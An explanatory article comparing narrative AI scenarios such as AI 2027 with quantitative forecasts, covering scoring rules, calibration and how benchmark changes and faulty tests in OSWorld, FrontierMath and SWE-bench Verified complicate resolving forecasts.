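# Forecasting AI progress: narrative scenarios and quantitative predictions

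## What are the two ways of forecasting AI progress?

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. Forecasters mostly work in one of two ways. Some write narrative scenarios, which are dated, step-by-step stories of how AI and the world around it might develop. Others make quantitative forecasts, which give a probability, a number or a range as the answer to a question that later events can settle. They call settling the question "resolution" and the rules for settling it, which they write in advance, "resolution criteria".

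Forecasts of both kinds are now old enough to compare with events, which raises three questions. The first is whether anyone can test a whole story or only individual details in it. The second is how to score a probability, since a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance isn't necessarily wrong if it doesn't happen. The third is whether people who work on AI or people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects better predict how AI systems will do on standard tests.

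### One claim in two forms

Forecasters have made both kinds of forecast about computer programming. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates a few years in which AI overtakes human beings, with a chapter for each period. In the mid-2025 chapter, AI systems that write software begin to work like employees, "taking instructions via Slack or Teams and making substantial code changes on their own". Sometimes they save hours or even days of work, but they are unreliable, the better ones are expensive, and people online share stories of tasks they have bungled in funny ways. A footnote adds a quantitative prediction that mid-2025 systems will score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects.

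*AI and Its Consequences*, an online essay with a list of predictions, covers the same subject by asking whether a leading AI system will score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. It gives this an 85% probability. The 90% refers to the share of problems solved, and the 85% is a degree of belief, unlike the 85% in the *AI 2027* footnote, which is a test score.

Besides a threshold, a deadline and a probability, a forecasting question needs a source whose published figures count as the answer. Some questions in the survey *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) name that source. One is whether OpenAI will have reported, by 31 December 2025, an AI system at "Medium" or higher for cybersecurity on its own risk scale. For SWE-bench Verified, the survey counts only scores from a single attempt at each problem, because a programmer at work can't normally use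 the hidden tests to pick the best of five attempts.

A forecast can also be a range. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), ten users of the forecasting website predicted the top score at the end of 2025. Their combined median was 94.2%, with half of the probability between 90.5% and 96.9%. Readers can use a range like this to find the probabilities for many yes-or-no questions. For instance, the users gave about a 75% chance of a score above 90.5% and an even chance of one above 94.2%.

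Compared with these questions, the footnote in *AI 2027* looks like an incomplete quantitative forecast. Its deadline, "mid-2025", is loose, and it has no rule about attempts. It also gives no probability, so a reader cannot tell how likely the writers thought a score of 75% was. Much of the surrounding chapter is even harder to judge as right or wrong. For example, it does not specify how many bungled tasks would make the systems "unreliable". The question about 90%, however, does not explain why scores should rise or what employers would do with such a system, which is mostly what the story is about.

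The two methods overlap in practice. Kokotajlo and colleagues put numbers in their footnotes and based the early chapters partly on trend extrapolation, which assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. Their work is still a narrative scenario because the numbers belong to one connected sequence of events, in which each chapter takes the previous ones as given.

### Best guesses and sets of alternatives

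People use the word "scenario" for two different things. One is a best-guess path, a single story that its author expects events to resemble. The other is a scenario set, several contrasting futures that an organisation writes so that planners can test their policies against each one. The organisation doesn't claim that events will resemble any of them.

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes a best-guess path for AI progress, written more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, wrote it for a workshop on short future histories, or "vignettes". He wrote a history of 2022, supposed that it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued in this way to 2026. He said he worked forwards because real events, unlike those in most stories, are not arranged to reach a known ending. Because each year builds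 on the ones before it, a mistake about 2022 affects every later year.

*What 2026 looks like* makes many predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. In the 2022 chapter, people pay for chatbots that are fun to talk to but erratic. In 2024, China and the United States use export controls and tariffs to fight over computer chips, and the largest training run takes about 5×10^25 elementary calculations. In 2025, AI systems play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts, and in 2026, AI assistants finally do serious economic work.

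Kokotajlo posted the story again the next day, as kokotajlod (2021), under the title *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. "Median" is a loose word here, because whole histories can't be ranked from low to high as test scores can. In the text, he made a more careful claim: he knew of no other story with similar detail that was clearly more plausible to him. He admitted that he had made things up to reach that level of detail, that some steps seemed implausible even to him, and that he expected the world to diverge from the story quickly. He asked critics who held the divergence against him to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. By that standard, a scenario should be judged against other scenarios, and a list of its errors is not enough to discredit it. Reviewers have nevertheless graded the story against later events.

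Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, which he founded after leaving OpenAI. In the scenario, AI systems that act on a user's behalf improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research itself, and by the end of the year they surpass people at every cognitive task. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a situation as a game, and on comments from more than 100 people. They drafted the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again.

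The website of *AI 2027* carries the sentence "Our goal is predictive accuracy" and describes the scenario as the team's best guess. Several statements by the same people make that claim narrower:

- A note that they added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and that their medians were somewhat later. The modal year is the single likeliest one. The median is the year by which the chance reaches one half. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think that a later date is more likely than not.
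- Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the team's material as a story, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers take it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading the team saw roughly one chance in five that events would move at least so quickly. Kokotajlo's own median for the explosive phase had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and they kept the earlier date partly because changing it would have been a nuisance.
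- Eli Lifland, another co-author, described the aim in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, as a story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vague statement is more likely to be true, he conceded, but he saw value in working out a specific hypothesis even if that hypothesis is unlikely.

Kokotajlo's introduction to the scenario has the most modest wording. He hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare.

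The writers also claim less for the later parts of the story. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvements and test scores. From 2027, the story depends on AI systems speeding up AI research, and the writers thought events could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than described. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. They wrote the race first, by asking what would happen next, and added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome as well. It would be odd to judge both endings as predictions, but the writers have since compared real progress with the pace of the earlier chapters.

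The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of five scenarios: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. By 2030, AI progress has slowed in the first two, continued at the current rate in the next two, and accelerated sharply in Take-Off. Scenarios with the same rate of progress differ in matters such as job losses, security and cooperation between countries.

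The office built its original set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It picked five factors that seemed important and uncertain, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. The staff removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they judged "most diverse and informative". For the 2026 edition, the office added job losses as a sixth factor and rewrote the evidence.

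It makes sense to choose diverse scenarios when the purpose is to find a policy's weak points, but their diversity doesn't show which future will arrive. The Government Office for Science calls its five scenarios tools and "not predictions", does not assess how likely they are, and expects the real future to mix elements of all five. They would therefore not be refuted if none of them had come true by 2030. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does not intervene, so they leave out the policies that ministers might adopt after reading them.

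Even so, the office calls its five scenarios plausible, and in the foreword Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, says it is clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030. The office also lists findings that are predictions in the ordinary sense, though vague ones, such as that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that a few large companies will continue to dominate the most advanced work.

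### Benchmarks and time horizons

Most quantitative forecasts about AI capability concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which AI systems' scores can be compared. Binksmith and colleagues based the first part of their survey on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 open-ended problems in machine learning research | Median skilled engineer with 8 hours: 0.66, where 0 is the starting code and 1 a reference solution |
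| SWE-bench Verified | 500 programming problems from real Python projects | No measured figure; the organisers expected any one professional to solve fewer than 100% |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions | At least one team solved each task; the fastest teams took from 2 minutes to about 25 hours |
| OSWorld | 369 everyday jobs on a computer, such as filling in a spreadsheet | 72.4% for computer science students who had not seen the tasks before |
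| FrontierMath | Hundreds of original mathematics problems | Typically hours or days of an expert's time per problem |

Forecasters like benchmarks because the tasks stay the same from one system to the next, which lets them extrapolate from past scores. Developers also often publish scores when they release a new system. Computers can do much of the scoring, as on SWE-bench Verified, where automatic tests check whether the repaired program works. A question about a benchmark score therefore leaves less to argue about when it resolves than a question such as "will AI assistants be useful?"

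But a score measures performance only on the tasks in the set, and how well it predicts performance on ordinary work is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of the survey, uses RE-Bench as an example. The benchmark's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and a lot of parallel work. A system could do well on RE-Bench without being able to automate that research.

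Forecasters disagree about how much this matters. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores next year and still differ by decades on when AI will match human workers, because only one thinks benchmarks are a good measure of progress towards that point. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. For the same reason, the second half of the survey covered topics other than benchmarks, such as AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology.

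An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. This expresses capability in a unit that people outside the field can picture. To measure it, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives the same tasks to skilled people and to AI systems and records how long the people take. A system's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon because systems succeed less often on longer tasks.

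The Government Office for Science, citing METR, puts the 50% horizon of the leading systems in software engineering at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. The second figure means that a system has an even chance of completing a job that would take a skilled person 12 hours. It does not measure how long the system takes or how long it can work without help. The office adds that the horizon covers particular tasks at partial reliability and does not imply the same independence in other kinds of work.

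Task length also has a practical limit, because somebody has to create the long tasks and pay people to do them. In a footnote that Manuel reproduces, *AI 2027* expected that year-long tasks would probably take too much money and time to create and try out on people.

### Domain experts and superforecasters

Organisers of forecasting studies draw on two main groups of people. One group is domain experts, who are picked for their professional knowledge of the field in question. A domain expert could be a machine learning researcher for a question about AI benchmarks, or an economist for a question about AI and wages. Most domain experts have never had a long series of forecasts scored.

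Superforecasters are people chosen for their high accuracy on many resolved questions, usually outside AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first paper on a recurring survey of AI forecasts, describes how they qualified. Most finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The others were added by the company that runs Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, after they did very well there. Follow-up research found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the questions in that research were about geopolitics, and a good record on elections and wars does not by itself show that a person can judge how fast a benchmark score will rise.

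Outside such studies, the labels are used more loosely. Alexander calls Lifland a superforecaster because he placed first in a different ranking, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's, but Lifland has also done research on AI, so he could be counted in either group. The 421 people who answered the survey by Binksmith and colleagues came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% of them claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less, so about one respondent in seven had more. The median answer is therefore evidence of what people who follow AI closely think, but not of what senior researchers or forecasters with a proven record think.

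## How is a quantitative forecast scored?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), scoring rules became a systematic method in the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology. The formulas are not specific to AI. They need an outcome, so they are little help with claims that no measurement can settle.

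### Yes-or-no questions

Let p be the probability that a forecaster gave to "yes", and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The two most common rules are:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Log score = ln(p) if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it does not

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

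Suppose three people forecast whether an AI system will pass 90% on some benchmark by the end of the year, and they give probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Log, if it happens | Log, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The bolder forecaster does better under both rules if the event happens and worse if it doesn't. The rules differ in how much they penalize an extreme mistake. Raising a forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.17 to the Brier score if the event doesn't happen, and that score can never exceed 1. The log score falls by 2.30 each time the forecaster divides the probability of the true outcome by ten, and it has no lower limit. Someone who gave the true outcome a probability of zero scores minus infinity,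 and their average stays at minus infinity however good their later forecasts are.

Organisers sometimes find this too harsh. FluSight, a US flu forecasting contest, cut the log score off at −10. But *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) points out that the cut-off removes the incentive to be fully honest, because forecasters get the same score whether they give a very unlikely event a tiny probability or none. Errors in settling questions cause a related problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a constant share of questions resolve wrongly, forecasters can improve their log score by avoiding extreme probabilities.

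Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, but scores depend on which version a study used. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes an older version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". This doubles every score, so a 60% forecast of something that happens gets 0.32, and always answering 50% gets 0.5.

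### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability b but reports p. The Brier score that she should expect is:

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²

= (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The second term doesn't depend on what she reports, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals b. She therefore expects the best score if she reports exactly what she believes.

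A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if honesty is the only best strategy. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. Some rules that look reasonable are not proper, such as scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes 70% should expect an average difference of 0.42 if she says 70% (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), but only 0.30 if she says 100%. Under this rule she should always answer 0% or 100%. Scoring by the share of questions on which a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper. An honest forecast does as well as any other under this rule, but 51% and 99% count the same, so she has no reason to report her true belief rather than another number on the same side.

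The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs several of the studies of AI forecasts, met this problem when it tried to make Brier scores easier to read. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose a "Brier Index", which is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, as a percentage. Perfect foresight gets 100% and a constant forecast of 50% gets 50%. They write that the index is still strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader objected in the comments that with a single question the index is just one minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The reader is right, because two scores can rank final results in the same order but rank expected results differently. A forecaster who believes 70% should expect an index of 58% if she is honest and 70% if she claims certainty.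 The index is still a fair way to present results from forecasters who were scored with the ordinary Brier score.

### Benchmark scores and other numbers

When the answer is a number, forecasters often give quantiles. A forecaster's 90% quantile is the value they think the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding, and the 50% quantile is the median. The Metaculus users' 25% and 75% quantiles for SWE-bench Verified were 90.5% and 96.9%, so they put half of their probability between those two scores.

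The usual way to score a quantile is the pinball loss. For a quantile at level t with value x, and an outcome y, it is:

t × (y − x) if the outcome is at or above the quantile

(1 − t) × (x − y) if the outcome is below it

For a 90% quantile, the pinball loss is 0.9 for each point by which the outcome exceeds the quantile and 0.1 for each point by which it falls short. Raising the quantile by one point therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 if the outcome is higher and adds 0.1 if it is lower. The two effects balance when the forecaster sees a one-in-ten chance of a higher outcome, which is what a 90% quantile means. So her expected pinball loss, too, is lowest when she reports what she believes.

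Suppose two people predict next year's top score on a benchmark. Both have a median of 65, but one gives 50 and 80 as the 10% and 90% quantiles, while the other gives 62 and 68.

| Outcome | Forecast | 10% quantile | 50% quantile | 90% quantile | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 50 / 65 / 80 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| 72 | 62 / 65 / 68 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| 66 | 50 / 65 / 80 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
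| 66 | 62 / 65 / 68 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The medians score the same, so the difference comes entirely from the outer quantiles. The narrow forecast scores better if the outcome lies between 59.6 and 70.4, and the wide one does otherwise. The narrow forecast can therefore score better even when the outcome falls a couple of points outside its own range.

Bracher and colleagues express the same idea as an interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the size of the miss. With an outcome of 72, the wide forecast scores 30 and the narrow one scores 6 + 10 × 4 = 46. Dividing each score by ten gives the combined loss on the two outer quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many research teams, asked for a median and 11 ranges and combined their scores in a weighted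 average.

With more and more quantiles, the forecast becomes a full probability distribution, and the usual score for that is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gives to a result of x or less, and the bracket is 1 if x is at least as high as the outcome y and 0 otherwise. Each squared term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the top score will be at most 60. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the CRPS as these Brier scores added together over every possible threshold. The CRPS is also roughly twice the average pinball loss over many evenly spaced quantiles.

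The CRPS is in the same units as the forecast, and lower is better. If a forecaster predicts 65 with no uncertainty and the outcome is 72, the score is 7, the absolute error. If the two forecasters in the example had drawn bell curves through their quantiles, an outcome of 72 would give the wide curve a score of about 4.4 and the narrow one about 5.7. An outcome of 66 would give them scores of about 2.8 and 0.7.

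Evaluators can also use the log score for numerical forecasts, but it does not reward a forecast for being close. Bracher and colleagues compare a fairly wide forecast centred on 60 with a narrower one centred on 80, for a count that turned out to be 190. The log score favours the first because it assigned slightly more probability to 190, while the weighted interval score favours the second because its quantiles were closer to 190. The researchers argue the second would have been more useful to someone planning hospital beds, but accept that the log score may be more suitable when a single badly misguided forecast would do great damage.

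### Calibration and coverage

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for her other probabilities. To check this, evaluators group her forecasts by probability and compare the probabilities in each group with how often the events happened. If only half of the events she calls 70% likely happen over a long series, she has been overconfident.

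Good calibration doesn't show that forecasts are informative. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking whether each of the 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 is chosen. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her favourites won 20% of the time rather than 10%, so her calibration is worse, although she clearly knew more. Her Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

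*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) shows that a badly calibrated expert can get a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated one. In its example, two experts each make 1,000 rain forecasts, with 100 at each of ten levels from 5% to 95%. For the first expert, it rains on exactly the predicted share of days at every level. For the second, it rains on one day in 100 at each level below 50% and on 99 in 100 at each level above. The second expert's Brier score is about half the first's (lower is better).

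Nane and Cooke see this as a reason to check calibration separately, since a user who took the second expert's 45% literally would be badly misled. But the second expert also told rainy days from dry ones almost perfectly, and a user who knew the expert's record could correct the numbers, so it is hard to call the Brier score wrong here. Another of their examples shows a more serious problem with relying on average scores alone. A person who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same score after 50 heads in 100 tosses as after 100 heads in a row.

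The equivalent check for ranges is interval coverage. If a forecaster gives many 80% ranges, about 80% of the outcomes should fall inside them. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater, calculates the share of locations where the range included the true value. Experts' ranges are often too narrow. Nane and Cooke analysed an existing set of 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies and found that too many outcomes fell at the extreme ends of the experts' distributions.

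Forecasters could easily game a coverage target. On a test scored from 0 to 100, someone could answer "0 to 100" nine times and give an absurd range the tenth time, for a coverage of 90%. Checking the width of the ranges too helps, but isn't always enough. Gneiting and Raftery tested three methods on 100,000 simulated forecasts each, and all three had very close to the intended 95% coverage. The method with the narrowest ranges on average got a worse interval score than one with slightly wider ranges, because the narrowest method's ranges shrank to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest.

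### Comparing forecasters

An average Brier score depends heavily on the questions. A forecaster who knows only how often an event usually happens gets an expected score of 0.25 on a question with an even chance, but 0.0475 on one with a 5% chance. Someone who mostly answers questions about unlikely events will therefore seem very accurate.

The mix of questions can affect who scores best even when everyone answers the same ones. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about rare events and 50 even-chance questions. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the even-chance questions averages 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers the score on the even-chance questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for a better overall average of about 0.10. If the rare events are the ones that matter, such as a sudden jump in what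 AI systems can do, ranking forecasters by average score may favor the wrong one.

The most direct remedy is to compare forecasters on identical questions. An evaluator can subtract one forecaster's score from the other's on each question and average the differences. Forecasters still have an incentive to report their true beliefs, because misreporting them can't change a rival's score. An evaluator can also compare a forecaster with a simple rule, such as trend extrapolation, to see whether the forecaster improved on it.

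Many evaluators prefer a ratio, the skill score, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that scores the same as the baseline. If the baseline has a Brier score of 0.20 and the forecaster has 0.12, her skill score is 0.4. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper, although for the Brier version the gain from misreporting one's beliefs becomes negligible with many independent questions. *EpiFlow* compares each forecasting model with every other and takes the geometric mean of the ratios between their average scores.

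When people answer different questions, evaluators have to estimate how hard each question was. The simplest method takes a forecaster's score on each question and subtracts the average score of everyone who answered it. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.10 on questions where others averaged 0.08, while another averages 0.20 where others averaged 0.26. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster has the worse raw score but the better adjusted score (−0.06 against 0.02). *An IRT forecasting model* uses item response theory, a method for analysing exams, to estimate question difficulty and forecaster expertise at the same time.

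These adjustments depend on which forecasters answered which questions, because a hard question can look easy if only good forecasters attempted it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises a similar concern about ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI systems and people by how well they forecast world events. The superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while newer AI systems answer different ones, so their scores can be compared only through the difficulty adjustment. The concern is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in how superforecasters rank.

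Scoring also needs a rule for skipped questions, or forecasters could avoid the hard ones. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) replaces a missing forecast with the crowd's forecast if the question came from a prediction market, and with 50% if it was generated from a dataset.

### Forecasts that people update

A question about AI may stay open for a year, and many platforms let people revise their answers as news arrives. The score then has to combine forecasts from different dates. The tournaments that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015 did this by averaging the Brier scores over all the days as well as all the questions.

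*Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) identifies a loophole in the simplest version, which counts only the days after a person's first forecast. Suppose a question is open for four months and the event happens. One forecaster says 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in successive months and gets an average Brier score of 0.075. Another makes no forecast until the last month, then says 0.9 and gets 0.01. The second forecaster's score is better (lower) because it leaves out the earlier months, when the question was harder.

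One fix is to fill the missing days with the group's average forecast. Schuler and colleagues argue that this still favours waiting, because the group's forecast also improves with time. They prefer the linear time-weighted Brier score, which gives later errors more weight because, they argue, later forecasts are easier. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first forecaster's score becomes 0.05. Someone who gave the same four probabilities in reverse order would get 0.10, although the unweighted averages are equal. They think a forecaster who starts out accurate and then becomes less so was probably lucky at the start.

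They tested the rules on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a geopolitical tournament. They found that the linear version gave superforecasters better scores than the other rules did, and took this as support for that version. This is fairly weak evidence, because researchers had picked those superforecasters by their Brier scores. The best weights also depend on the purpose. A government that has to decide in January whether to prepare for an AI system expected in December needs a good forecast in January, because later corrections may come too late to help.

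### Why a few results say little about skill

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. One forecaster says 60% and another says 90%. The first is exactly right, but the second gets the better Brier score whenever the event happens, so on a single question the worse forecaster beats the better one 60% of the time.

More questions help if they are independent. After ten such questions, the overconfident forecaster is ahead only if at least eight of the events happen, which has a probability of about 17%. After 50 questions, the probability that the overconfident forecaster is ahead is about 1%. Differences between good forecasters are usually much smaller than the gap between 0.6 and 0.9, so comparing them takes more questions.

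Now suppose the ten questions are about whether AI systems will pass a certain score on each of ten benchmarks, and all ten outcomes depend on whether one new training method works. Either all ten events happen or none does. The overconfident forecaster is then ahead 60% of the time, just as with one question, because the other nine provide no new information about who is better.

Most sets of questions lie between these extremes. If the scores on every pair of questions have a correlation of r, an evaluator learns as much about a forecaster's average from n questions as from n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2. Writing more questions about the same advance therefore adds little information.

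When the outcomes of many questions are correlated, forecasters can also get top scores by gambling. Paleka and colleagues consider forecasts made before the 2024 US presidential election about policy in 2025. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners and gets a middling score either way. A gambler picks one winner and answers every question as though that result were certain, which gives roughly an even chance of an outstanding score. With many contestants, the top scorer may well have gambled this way. A forecaster who assumed that AI progress would suddenly speed up, or stop, could top a ranking of AI forecasts for the same reason.

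Published sample sizes can hide this problem. An earlier version of *ForecastBench* (Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists 498 scored forecasts for each human group, but these come from 200 questions, because some questions ask about the same quantity 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead. The superforecasters' combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096 (95% confidence interval 0.076 to 0.116), and the public's had a score of 0.121 (0.101 to 0.141). Although the intervals overlap, the gap was statistically significant (p < 0.001) in a test that compared the two groups on the same questions. Such a test removes the variation caused by some questions being harder for everyone.

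That variation can be far larger than the differences between people. Nane and Cooke examined a study in which 20 experts on ice sheets each estimated 16 known quantities. Differences between the quantities explained about 55% of the variation in where the true values fell in the experts' distributions, while differences between the experts explained less than 2%.

Even when forecasters answer the same questions, those questions may depend on one another. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common statistical test for comparing forecasters has no widely accepted extension for several series of forecasts that depend on one another. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods and varying both the forecast dates and the outcome dates. Otherwise the same unknown, such as who will win an election or whether a training method will work, can decide the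 results in every period.

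## What goes wrong when a forecast about AI is settled?

Applying a scoring rule requires a known outcome, but the outcome of an AI question is often uncertain because the test or its reporting can change between the forecast and its resolution. A benchmark's maintainers may replace or correct its tasks, another organisation may run it differently, or a company may stop publishing the figure that the question depends on.

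### Different tasks under the same name

Binksmith and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the top score at the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. According to Epoch AI, they have since rewritten 10% of the instructions, and another 10% of the tasks use live web data, so those tasks can become easier or harder even if nobody edits them.

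The recorded outcome also changed when Epoch AI corrected it from 66.3% to 72.6%. The correction doubled the error of the median forecast, which was 60%, from 6.3 to 12.6 points. It also moved the result from below the human score of 72.4% to just above it, so the answer to a yes-or-no question about matching people would have changed from "no" to "yes". That comparison was doubtful anyway, because the people had worked on the older tasks.

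Even a benchmark's name can change. In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic replaced "OSWorld" with "OSWorld-Verified" throughout its report on a new model, the Claude Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026), according to the report's list of changes. By July, the company was reporting scores on "OSWorld 2.0". A forecaster who wrote only "OSWorld" in 2025 could have meant any of these.

Epoch AI revised FrontierMath because many of its problems contained errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43. If a system had solved 20 of the 50, and none of the seven removed, its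 score would rise from 40% to 46.5% without any improvement in the system.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised scores but left the ranking of systems broadly similar. A question about which company will lead is therefore less likely to be settled wrongly than one about whether the top score will pass 50%. The correction also makes the survey's most accurate forecast less impressive. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome of 40.7% came from the uncorrected problems.

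### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from repairs that programmers made to 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system gets the code from before the repair and a description of the fault, but doesn't see the tests that will check its work. OpenAI created the set in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and the company kept 500.

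In February 2026 the company published a second check, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covered 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded one particular way of writing the repair. One test, for instance, looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
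- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The engineers found faulty tests in 59.4% of the 138 problems they checked, which is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because they did not check the other 362. If no system could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The top score at the time was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier, so the faulty tests seemed a likely reason for the slowdown.

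Later scores show there was no such limit. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 averaged 96.0% over five trials, failing about 20 problems per trial, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Even if all 20 were among the 82 faulty problems, it passed the other 62. Epoch AI had already doubted that faulty problems were holding scores near 80%, and it was right, although it had assumed an error rate of only 5–10%, or 25 to 50 problems.

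A system can pass an unfair test if it guesses what the test requires, or if it saw the original repair during training. OpenAI found evidence of the second. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems it had considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required an option that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned both the option and the approximate software version that introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of problems or repairs from memory. A high score may therefore reflect memory as well as skill, and the 96.0% does not show how much each contributed.

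This affects the question in *AI and Its Consequences* about a score above 90% by the end of August 2026. If a developer's own figure counts, the answer is yes, and the essay's 85% forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.0225. But OpenAI had by then stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is now labeled "Flawed". The forecast was right about the score, but it's less clear how well the score measures programming ability.

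The tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects, which account for 95 of the 500 problems, to review solutions that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have accepted many of these solutions into their projects.

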